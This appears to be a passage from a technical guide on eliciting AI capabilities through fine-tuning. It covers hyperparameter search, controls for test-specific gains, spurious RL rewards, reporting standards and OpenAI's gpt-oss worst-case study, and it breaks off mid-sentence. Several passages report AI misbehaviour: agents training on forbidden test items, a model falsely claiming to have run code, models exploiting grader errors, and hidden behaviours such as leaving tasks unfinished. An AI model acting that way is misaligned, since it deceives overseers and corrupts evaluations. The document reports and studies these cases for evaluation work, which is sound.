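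Random search can miss a narrow peak. In the Gemma example, two of the 12 rates scored within half a point of the best. If a sixth of the range is that good, at least one of 12 random draws lands there with probability $1-(5/6)^{12} = 89\%$, whereas a sufficiently fine grid always has a point there.

Automated methods such as Bayesian optimisation use the scores so far to choose the next configuration. They may find a good one sooner, but Dodge and colleagues note that they are harder to reproduce and to run in parallel. Manual tuning is the hardest to reproduce because it depends on one person's judgement. The expected-best formula assumes independent random draws, so it doesn't apply when earlier scores guide the search. According to *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), random search is a surprisingly strong baseline when there are not too many settings.

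Language models can also suggest configurations. LLMTuna, a tool released with *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), gives a language model the history of settings and validation scores, and optionally notes or training code, and asks it for the next configuration. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared language models with classical search methods on small training runs with equal budgets. Within a fixed set of options, the classical methods did better, mainly because avoiding runs that exceeded the GPU's memory mattered more than trying varied settings. The best result came from a hybrid that used the language model for 30% of the trials. The strongest models in the comparison, such as Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the best available.

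### AI agents that run the whole search

An AI agent can also choose the data, write the training code and decide what to try next. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such agents can train a model.

Each agent had ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve a small base model on a given benchmark. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the original base models and 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving when the ten hours ended.

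The agents could score their models on the target benchmark as they worked, so some of their gains may come from choosing models that scored well by chance. Some agents also broke the rule against training on test items. An automatic judge flagged 23 cases, 12 of them among Opus 4.6's 84 runs. An evaluator who uses an agent should therefore give the agent only the validation set and keep the test items out of its reach.

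Agents also tend to stay with their first approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 runs from this benchmark. Only 2.1% of the steps between consecutive training runs changed the training method, the data source or the sequence of stages. Claude Code usually began with full-weight SFT and Codex CLI with adapters, whatever the task. The agents spent the rest of their time on details such as learning rates and data formats.

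Lim and colleagues then took one unfinished run on each of three benchmarks and told the agent to switch to a different approach. With the same remaining budget, the new branch scored higher than the agent's original continuation on all three, with the largest gain, 17.44 points, on GSM8K. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept its approach. Three runs are too few to estimate how often switching helps, but they show that a search can level off well below what the model can reach. Before taking a flat curve as the model's limit, an evaluator should try at least one substantially different method, such as RL after SFT or a new source of demonstrations.

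Newer agents don't necessarily solve these problems. In preliminary tests, Lim and colleagues found that Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave highly variable results or contaminated the training data.

### Equal tuning when comparing models

A model that gets more trials has more chances to do well. Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers with 50 random trials each. The simpler one had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten trials, and the more complex one scored higher with more. A claim that one model is better should therefore state the tuning budget.

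A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still support a conclusion in one direction. If a model tuned with 5 trials beats one tuned with 50 on fresh test items, more tuning would only increase its lead. If the model with 50 trials wins, the difference may come from the model, the tuning or both.

Giving two models the same number of trials doesn't guarantee equal effort in the search. A trial on a larger model takes more compute, and the search for a popular model can start in a better range because people already know which settings suit it. The evaluator can give each model the same compute as well as the same number of trials, and check that neither model's best setting lies at the edge of its range.

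### How much effort is enough

No search can prove that a better configuration doesn't exist. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. It says that putting in more effort than such an actor would is probably too conservative, and leaves the right amount as an open question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company's framework that ties elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers but doesn't specify how much compute to use for fine-tuning.

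The evaluator can set the search budget from the threat model before seeing any scores, then judge whether further searching could change the decision. Suppose the elicited score is 52% and extra safeguards apply at 55%. If the last doubling of the number of trials added 2 points, more than luck would explain, another doubling could plausibly bring the score to the threshold, and the search should continue. If it added 0.2 points and a different training method did no better, more trials of the same kind are unlikely to change the decision, and the money would be better spent on a larger test set.

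## Telling general gains from gains tied to one test

A score can mislead even without leaks or selection bias, because a model can learn patterns specific to a test instead of the skill the test is meant to measure. Suppose B is the right answer to 40% of the questions on a multiple-choice test. A model that learns to choose B when it would otherwise guess will gain points, even on questions it has never seen.

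Tests have other recurring patterns. Wrong options may contain words such as "always" and "never" more often than right ones. A mathematics test may reuse a few solution templates, so a model can apply the usual steps without working out whether they fit. If a program or another model does the grading, the model being trained can learn to give answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

Memorising a training item helps only with that item and close copies, so rescoring without the leaked items corrects most of the error. Neither a grouped split nor a search for leaked items will reveal a habit, because it helps with the whole test. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training it on the test's questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Even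 the top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the closest example, so a search for copies would probably find little.

### Training with the useful information removed

A negative control repeats the training without the ingredient that should matter. If the score still rises, something else caused at least part of the gain.

One such control is to keep the training questions but shuffle their answers at random, which preserves how often each letter is correct. If accuracy on held-out questions still rises, the model has gained from the answer format or the letter frequencies rather than from correct answers. A fall is harder to interpret, because most of the shuffled answers are wrong and long training on them can damage a model, so early checkpoints are more informative than late ones.

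Training on format alone avoids that damage. The evaluator collects the model's own answers from before training, rewrites them in the required form and trains the model on them, whether or not they are right. If this produces the whole gain, there is no evidence that the task examples added anything beyond format. The elicited score may still be accurate, since a format mismatch alone may have lowered the original score.

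To look for giveaways in the options, the evaluator can train and test a copy of the model on the answer options without the questions. With four options and no giveaways, it should score about 25%. If it scores 33%, a model that knows a share $k$ of the answers could score

$$k + (1-k) \times 0.33$$

by using the giveaways on the rest. For $k = 0.5$ that is 66.5%, compared with 62.5% from blind guessing, so the giveaways would add 4 points. This assumes that they work equally well on the questions the model can't answer. A score above 25% can also reflect real knowledge, for instance if only one option is a true statement. Reading the questions that the copy gets right helps to distinguish these cases, and shuffling the order of the options removes any benefit from their position.

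### Testing on other questions

A transfer test evaluates the same trained model on a different benchmark. The most useful second benchmark tests the same skill but has different authors and a different question format. If the model also improves on it, the gain is probably general. If it doesn't, the model may have learned patterns specific to the first benchmark, but the second may also be harder or need a skill that the training didn't cover. Two multiple-choice benchmarks can share such patterns, so if the first is multiple-choice, a free-response benchmark is a better second one.

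Newer questions from the same source are a weaker check. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) tested trained models on 904 pairs of papers that were newer than the original Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The five Qwen2.5 models improved by 14.6 to 42.9 points and Llama by 13.3, so memory of those papers from pretraining can't explain the gains. But if the new pairs were built in the same way as the training pairs, a habit that only helps on pairs built that way would have raised these scores too.

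Holding out whole topics has the same limitation. If training on algebra raises the score on geometry, the model has learned more than algebra, as happened with the password-locked models. But it may have learned how the test's writers write wrong options, which could be the same in both topics. A gain that disappears on the held-out topics suggests the model learned topic-specific material, which may be what the evaluator wanted to elicit.

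### Control models

The evaluator can also give the same training to a control model that probably lacks the ability. If the target model gains 20 points and the control gains 15, this suggests that the training can produce most of that gain even in a model that started without the ability. The control may have learned habits specific to the test or the skill itself, and a second benchmark can help show which.

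Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used control models to look for hidden behaviours. They trained a randomly chosen share $p$ of a model's adapter parameters on examples of a behaviour, then compared the result with training the whole adapter:

$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a share } p}{\text{behaviour score after training all}}.$$

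A high $R$ at a small $p$ suggests that the model already had the behaviour and needed little change to show it.

One experiment compared Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to write emotionally distressed replies after several turns of conversation, with two controls that don't, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. All three were trained on the same 450 examples of distressed replies. With only 15–25% of the adapter trained, Gemma reached about the same level as with the full adapter trained, while the controls stayed well below the levels they reached with full training.

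Kane and colleagues also used control datasets. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but a large search had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter trained, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours.

The results depended heavily on how many parameters were trained. Training too few taught no model anything, while training all of them made the models with and without the behaviour look alike. An evaluator who gives a control model only one heavy round of training could therefore miss a real difference. The method can also fail at every small share of parameters. In one set of experiments, all five models struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already had this hidden behaviour.

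Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. They also studied what models tend to do, and any of these models could produce the behaviour if trained to. When the method is used to measure an ability instead, the control model should be about as good at learning as the target. A much weaker control might fail to learn patterns specific to the test, and its small gain would then make the target's gain look more general than it is.

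### Training on the test task

Long before an evaluator sees a model, its developers can train it to do the kind of task a test contains. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it cheating. In late 2023, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing pretraining data based on benchmark results.

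To measure the effect, they fitted the accuracy $A$ of 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, to

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the compute below which models only guess, and $r$ is the accuracy from guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, and it nearly disappeared after both groups received the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning ran for three epochs, on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

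To recreate the newer models' lead, they then fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same data for one epoch. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When they fine-tuned both groups further, the difference disappeared.

A second experiment changed only the question format. ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use cloze scoring, in which the model isn't shown the options and its answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead with this scoring. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Switching MMLU to cloze scoring removed the lead there. Memorised questions can't easily explain this pattern, since the questions stayed the same. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice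 questions but did not necessarily have more knowledge.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore propose giving every model the same, sufficient fine-tuning on the task before comparing them. On GSM8K, this changed models' ranks by an average of 7.7 places, and one model's rank by 21.

One objection is the compute required, since fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Suitable data may also be unavailable, especially if a developer trained on private material. Wang and Heckel point out that the training questions for MMLU are mostly reading comprehension, while the test is about general knowledge.

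The method also assumes that extra practice eventually stops helping, so that models with different amounts of earlier practice end up equally prepared. On two harder tests, fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead by only 19% (MMLU Pro) and 33% (the hardest MATH problems). Part of the reason may be that MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The rest could be a real difference in ability.

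Another possible explanation for the GSM8K result is that the older models caught up by learning mathematics, since training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach the skill as well as habits suited to the test. The cloze experiment rules this out only for multiple-choice tests. Equal fine-tuning shows that the older models can reach the same score with some extra training, which is what an evaluator needs to know when estimating $S^*$, but it doesn't show that the newer models' original lead was an illusion.

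Wang and Heckel's RL method needs no training set beyond one labelled example, after which it relies on majority voting among the model's own answers. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points, but almost all of this lead disappeared after every model was trained with the RL method. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept their lead, which suggests that learning from a stronger model's solutions had produced a more lasting improvement.

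### Random and wrong rewards

In RL, the equivalent of shuffled labels is a reward unrelated to the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before this training.

| Which answers earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching the original model's most common one | 27.1 |
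| The same, using only problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. A researcher who had tried only the reward for correct answers might have concluded that this feedback taught the model to solve many more problems. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse.

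Shao and colleagues explain the gains by a habit that the model already had. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and it got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score to

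$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5\%,$$

which is about half of the 21.4-point gain. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points without any training.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habit because of clipping in GRPO. The algorithm stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, so the limit never blocks an increase, but it can block a decrease. Over many steps, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a consistent gain.

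Wu and colleagues think contamination is the more likely explanation. In their completion test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

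Poor baselines also explain some of these gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model did when tested properly. Better prompts, answer parsing and sampling settings could have produced the reported gains without training. Wu and colleagues also found that much of Qwen's apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to a chat template that had lowered its initial score.

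Contamination and poor baselines don't explain everything. Mao and colleagues got large gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems, where leaked answers are an unlikely cause. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. An OLMo-2 checkpoint that started at 20.5% on real problems reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so the training must have helped it use abilities it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be as superficial as a better way of producing answers.

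Their results may be compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, because gains from random rewards are erratic. At the checkpoint with the largest average gain, four of eight runs reached 59% or more, but the average score fell at some neighbouring checkpoints.

Researchers also disagree about clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains to model strength, because a strong model gives fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. But when Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same answers and rewards, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward signals, describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

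An evaluator can use random rewards as a control without settling this debate. If random rewards raise the score nearly as much as correct ones, the gain is poor evidence that the model learned from the feedback. The higher score may still be a fair measure of ability if the gain carries over to questions newer than the model. The control needs several seeds, because one run may miss the effect.

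### Learning the grader's mistakes

RL rewards whatever the grader accepts. In multiple choice, faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right letter and earns the full reward. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) notes that the number of options determines how often a guess is right. A model that grades free-text answers can have less predictable faults, such as accepting a confident summary instead of a proof.

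Researchers can check whether a gain is tied to the grader used in training by scoring the same outputs with a second grader that played no part in training, and by having people read a sample. If the training grader shows a gain of 20 points and the second grader shows 8, the other 12 points may come from the training grader's mistakes. The second grader should work differently from the training grader, since two similar models may make the same mistakes.

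A control model is less useful here. *Checking the Checkers* explains that a model can't exploit a grader's error if it is too weak to produce the answers that trigger it. The paper also cites a study in which Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit the grader, while Qwen models of similar size did. So even if one model doesn't exploit a grader, another might.

### Dividing a 20-point gain

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score on benchmark A from 40% to 60%. The evaluator also trains a copy on format alone and tests all three versions on benchmark B, which measures the same skill with questions in a different style.

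| Version | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 38% |
| Format-only training | 49% | 44% |
| Full training | 60% | 51% |

Format-only training produces 9 of the 20 points that full training gains on test A. Compared with format-only training, full training adds 11 points on A but only 7 on test B, so 7 points seem to carry over and the other 4 seem to be specific to A. Comparing full training with the original model on B would show a gain of 13 points, but some of those come from format.

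The original 40% was too low, so the 9 format points belong in the elicited score. Only the 4 habit points need to be subtracted, which leaves an estimate of 56% for the model's ability on A.

This division assumes that the effects add up, which they often don't. Suppose the original model knows the answer to 50% of the questions and puts 80% of its answers in a readable form, so it scores 40%. Full training raises the share of answers it knows to 61.2% and the share in readable form to 98%, so it scores 60%. Improving the format first adds 9 points, and improving the knowledge then adds 11. In the opposite order, knowledge adds 9 points and format adds 11.

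It also assumes that format-only training changes nothing but format. When Shao and colleagues rewarded a model for boxed answers, the model also wrote more code, so part of the gain from such training can come from a better way of solving problems.

The split of the 11-point gain on A into 4 test-specific points and 7 general ones also depends on benchmark B. If B is harder or less sensitive to the skill, a fully general gain of 11 points on A might appear as only 7 on B. If the same habits help the model on both tests, some of the 7 points come from habit too. When A is multiple choice, the options-only test can check the 4 points directly.

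Chance could also produce a 4-point difference. With 500 items in each test, the 11-point and 7-point gains might each have a standard error of about 2 points. The standard error of their difference is then $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} \approx 2.8$ points, so the 4 points attributed to habit could easily be zero. With 2,000 items in each test, that error would fall to about 1.4 points, not counting variation between training runs.

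## Reporting the training so that others can repeat and judge it

A score of 52% after fine-tuning could come from a careful search or from one run at a poor learning rate. Readers can tell which only if the report describes the training in detail.

### Repeating, reproducing and judging

Repeating a run means using the same weights, data, code and settings again. This shows whether the procedure gives the reported score, and extra seeds show how much the score varies. Repeating a run doesn't expose a bug, because the new run has the same bug.

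A second team can try to reproduce a result by writing its own training program from the report's description. Two teams are unlikely to make the same programming mistake, so matching results are stronger evidence than a rerun of the original code. Differing results are harder to interpret, because the difference may come from a setting the report left out. But if the second team gets a clearly higher elicited score on clean test items, the first team under-elicited the model, whatever the reason for the difference. A lower score may only mean that the second team trained the model badly.

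Sometimes outsiders can do neither, because the weights or the data are secret or too dangerous to release, so they have to judge the result from the report. They can ask which way each likely error would push the score, whether the protocol passed a positive control, and whether anyone independent has seen the training logs.

### What to include

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
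| Exact model version, with a file hash or revision number | Two checkpoints with the same name can score differently |
| Source of the training data and the rule for splitting it | Related items may be on both sides of a random split |
| Method and results of the overlap checks | A search for shared phrases misses paraphrases |
| One full training example, with template markers and the tokens that count in the loss | A wrong template or mask can hide an ability |
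| Adapter rank, $\alpha$, layers and starting values, or a statement that all weights changed | The best learning rate depends on all of these |
| Optimiser, peak learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of steps | The peak rate alone doesn't determine how much training the model got |
| Every configuration tried, with its validation score | The best setting may lie at the edge of the range |
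| Number of runs, including crashed and abandoned ones | The best of 40 runs includes more luck than the best of 3 |
| Rule for choosing the final model, and the data it used | Choosing on test items inflates the score |
| Seeds for training and for testing | Others can repeat the run and separate the two sources of variation |
| Software versions and hardware | Libraries differ in their defaults and in how they average the loss |
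| Compute for the whole search, and the team's time and skills | The score applies only to this budget |
| Sampling settings and the marking program | A low token limit or a strict extractor can lower the score |
| Every output and its mark, by item and by run | Others can rescore the answers without any training |

Most of these details are already in the configuration files and logs that training programs write, so publishing them takes little extra work.

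A report should give the average score both with and without failed runs, and state the rule for calling a run failed. Suppose five runs score 52%, 54%, 53%, 9% and 51%. The average is 43.8% with the failed run and 52.5% without it. Dropping it can be reasonable, since someone who wanted to use the model would notice the failure on validation data and train again. But an evaluator who decides which runs failed after seeing the test scores can raise the average by dropping runs that scored low.

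The item-level results are the most useful part for future readers. If someone later finds leaked test items or a bug in the marking program, they can correct the score from the saved outputs. They can also compare the model with a newer one question by question.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues' worst-case study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. It also illustrates how a developer may publish some details of such training but omit others.

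OpenAI's researchers started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b and continued its RL training with the company's own software. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0%. They also trained the biology version to use a web browser, and trained it on public question sets, internal data and a synthetic set. For the synthetic set, OpenAI's o3 model put errors into laboratory protocols from the internet, and gpt-oss learned to find them. The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system or decoding a file to find a hidden string.

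For cybersecurity, the team trained on high-school, college and uncategorised challenges, used a separate benchmark called Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional challenges for the final test. They removed the Cybench challenges that overlapped with their other sets. Because the model could browse the web, they blocked sites with published solutions, and they saw no cheating through the browser.

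The biology split is harder to assess. One of the tests, ProtocolQA, has questions about what went wrong in published laboratory protocols, and the synthetic training data also came from protocols on the internet. The paper describes no check for protocols that appear in both. But any overlap would have raised the score, and the model still did worse than human experts, so this omission doesn't undermine the conclusion. The model also fell short of the expert threshold on a new test, which the team based on 52 protocols that experts had used themselves and that were not online.

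The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and scored lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which its framework treats a model as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm. Training slightly raised the score on the professional hacking challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. The team also tried SFT on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3 and letting the model choose between several possible next steps. Neither added more than 4 points.

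The paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) together disclose the following:

| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b | The checkpoint itself |
| Data | Names of the public sets, types of internal data, number of hacking challenges | The internal data and the proportions of the mixture |
| Training | RL with tools, at the highest reasoning setting | Learning rate, batch size and number of steps |
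| Search | "Mild" tuning of the refusal stage, and advice from OpenAI researchers on the best settings | The settings tried, the number of runs and the seeds |
| Selection | Early stopping on Cybench for the cybersecurity version | Any validation set for the biology version |
| Testing | 16 attempts per hacking challenge, scored on the chance of success within 12 | Results for each challenge |
| Compute | The attacker's assumed budget | The compute OpenAI used |

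Without the search details, a reader can't tell whether the hacking score barely moved because the model was near its limit or because the RL run used poor settings. Wallace and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the small gain. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. They also tried several methods, which makes a simple mistake less likely. But they report no positive control, and they acknowledge that limited training data and simple tools may have kept the scores too low.

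Results for each challenge would also help readers interpret the scores. Under the usual formula for success within 12 attempts, a challenge that the model solved once in 16 attempts counts as

$$1 - \binom{15}{12}\Big/\binom{16}{12} = 75\%$$

solved, and one that it solved twice counts as 95%. A high score could therefore come from reliable skill or from many rare successes, which matter less if an attacker has only one chance.

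Some published details are inconsistent. The paper describes the error bars on its hacking results as 95% intervals, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes them 90% intervals. They also don't account for the choice of test challenges or the variation between training runs. The paper describes 54% on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card calls it the experts' consensus score. The paper also reports that all models scored 0% in simulated networks unless they had hints, but the model card reports that no model solved any of them even with hints. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain this last difference. None of this changes the main conclusion, but readers could resolve such questions themselves if they had the raw results.

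Although nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment exactly, anyone can download the released model and train it with new code on the public datasets. Much higher scores on the same tests would show that OpenAI had under-elicited the model.

Other evaluators have disclosed more. Taylor and colleagues, for example, published their training settings and their rule for choosing a checkpoint, so readers could judge both. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures about elicitation. Its examples for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 include flexible token limits in hacking tests and results from five attempts in tests related to weapons. Such details help a reader judge the testing, but not whether any fine-tuning was good enough.

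### What official guidance requires

The most detailed requirements are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to use elicitation methods that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", and the Code gives fine-tuning as an example. They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant scenario. Their report to the EU's AI Office must describe "how the model was elicited" and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

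The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible. Developers can show this by having independent third parties reproduce them, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of their data, code and elicitation techniques. The Code lists signs of accurate results, such as keeping test data out of training and rerunning evaluations under different conditions. It doesn't mention learning rates, training seeds or failed runs. A developer could therefore describe its elicitation in general terms and leave out the details a reader most needs to detect a poor search, although the AI Office can ask for a detailed description of the evaluations.

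Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, published *Best Practice* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* says that evaluators who adjust their protocol as they go should record "what was changed, why it was changed, and how the change affected results". For fine-tuning, this would mean logging the whole search for a training setup. It also warns that elicitation can overfit and so overstate a capability.

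The US standards agency NIST announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments by 31 March 2026. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes the guide as a set of voluntary practices in three stages, the last being analysing and reporting results. The guide covers benchmark tests in general, so an evaluator would still need a separate list of what to report about the training.

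Researchers have also proposed reporting standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers chemical and biological evaluations. It criticises reports that call a model better than the average human without saying which humans, and reports of tests run only on the version with safeguards. It also mentions that the UK's AI institute has issued its own elicitation guidelines. *EvalCards* (2025) argues that reporting standards have not kept pace with the spread of language models.

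### Withholding dangerous details

Full disclosure can help an attacker. A report on biological weapons could contain training examples that work as instructions, and the fine-tuned weights would be even more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues kept their fine-tuned weights private and published only a high-level account of the training, to avoid helping adversaries repeat it.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights, the training examples, the prompts and the model's answers. It is much weaker for the number of runs, the seeds, the split rule and the selection rule, from which an attacker would learn almost nothing about biology. Learning rates are in between. An attacker can find a good one with a few runs on a small model, but for RL on a large model, a published setting could save them a lot of money. The evaluator can instead give relative figures, for instance that the best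 rate was in the middle of a 100-fold range and that tripling it lowered the score by 2 points. Readers can then see that the search went far enough without being told the rate.

Commercial secrecy is a separate reason for omitting details. The Code lets developers remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary, but the AI Office gets the full report unless national security law requires redactions. Public reports should give the reason for each omission, because readers may accept withholding details that would help someone make a weapon but be skeptical about withholding details that would help a competitor.

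A private audit can partly replace publication, and it can also improve the experiment. METR (2025) reviewed the gpt-oss study under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI provided an early draft, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from tests of another fine-tuned model, and answered questions. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One was to train on biology data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI responded by adding the synthetic protocols with errors. OpenAI also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models.

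The audit had limits. The materials METR lists don't include training logs or code, so METR could not confirm, for example, that the learning rate was well chosen. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR counts eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, and OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

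METR also asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them, so readers can't check how close the scores came. Before testing, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash of a file containing its thresholds and protocol. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so an auditor who later receives the file can confirm that nobody has altered it. The file should include some random text, because otherwise anyone could guess a threshold such as 55% and check the guess against the hash.

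With a sealed test set, an outside body keeps the questions, runs the model on them and publishes the score. NIST has started a programme of this kind, initially for models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A sealed test makes leakage and selection on test items much less likely, but it can't detect under-elicitation. If a developer submits a badly trained model, it will get an accurate but low score, and someone has to examine the search or train the model independently to discover that the training was at fault.

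### A sample report

The following report describes an invented experiment on computer network faults, again with a 55% threshold for extra safeguards.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron-8B-Instruct, revision 7c1e04, BF16 format |
| Budget | 1,000 training questions, 100 GPU-hours, two engineers for two weeks |
| Data | 1,600 four-option questions with worked solutions, five from each of 320 incident reports |
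| Split | By incident: 1,000 training, 200 validation and 400 test questions |
| Overlap | Phrase search, embeddings and a language-model judge; two people read 31 flagged pairs and removed six training questions |
| Format | Heron's own chat template; solution first, letter last; loss on the answer and end token only |
| Adapter | LoRA, rank 32, $\alpha$ = 32, all attention and MLP matrices, $A$ random and $B$ zero |
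| Training | AdamW, batch size 16, no weight decay or dropout, 5% warm-up, cosine decay to zero |
| Search | LoRA at five rates from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-3}$, each for 2, 4 and 8 epochs; full weights at five rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, for 4 epochs |
| Selection | Highest validation accuracy, with ties going to the shorter run |
| Chosen settings | LoRA, $3 \times 10^{-4}$, 4 epochs (252 steps); 57.5% on validation, against 54.0% and 55.0% at the neighbouring rates and 56.0% for the best full-weight run |
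| Runs | 43 in total: 20 for the search, 5 final, 17 for the control and 1 stopped by a hardware fault; 6 diverged, all at $3 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Seeds | 1 for the search, 11 to 15 for the final runs |
| Software and compute | PyTorch 2.9.1, Transformers 4.57.3, PEFT 0.18.0; 67.5 hours on H100 GPUs, including testing and the control |
| Testing | Temperature 0, one attempt, limit of 2,048 tokens; 6 of 2,000 answers reached the limit |
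| Positive control | Password-locked copy, same LoRA search: 26% locked, 61% after training, 66% with the password (88% of the gap) |
| Before training | 188 of 400 correct (47.0%), with the same marking program |
| Final runs | 206, 211, 204, 213 and 206 of 400 correct; average 52.0% |
| Uncertainty | Standard error 3.0 points, allowing for related questions and seeds; 95% interval 46% to 58% |
| Released files | Code, logs, training data and 2,000 marks by item and run; test questions stay private to prevent leakage |

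To conclude that Heron-8B can't reach 55% would claim too much. The interval includes 55%, the control recovered only part of a known ability, and the team didn't try RL. To call the experiment inconclusive and stop there would claim too little, because a small budget was enough to reach about twice the 25% expected from guessing. A fair conclusion would be:

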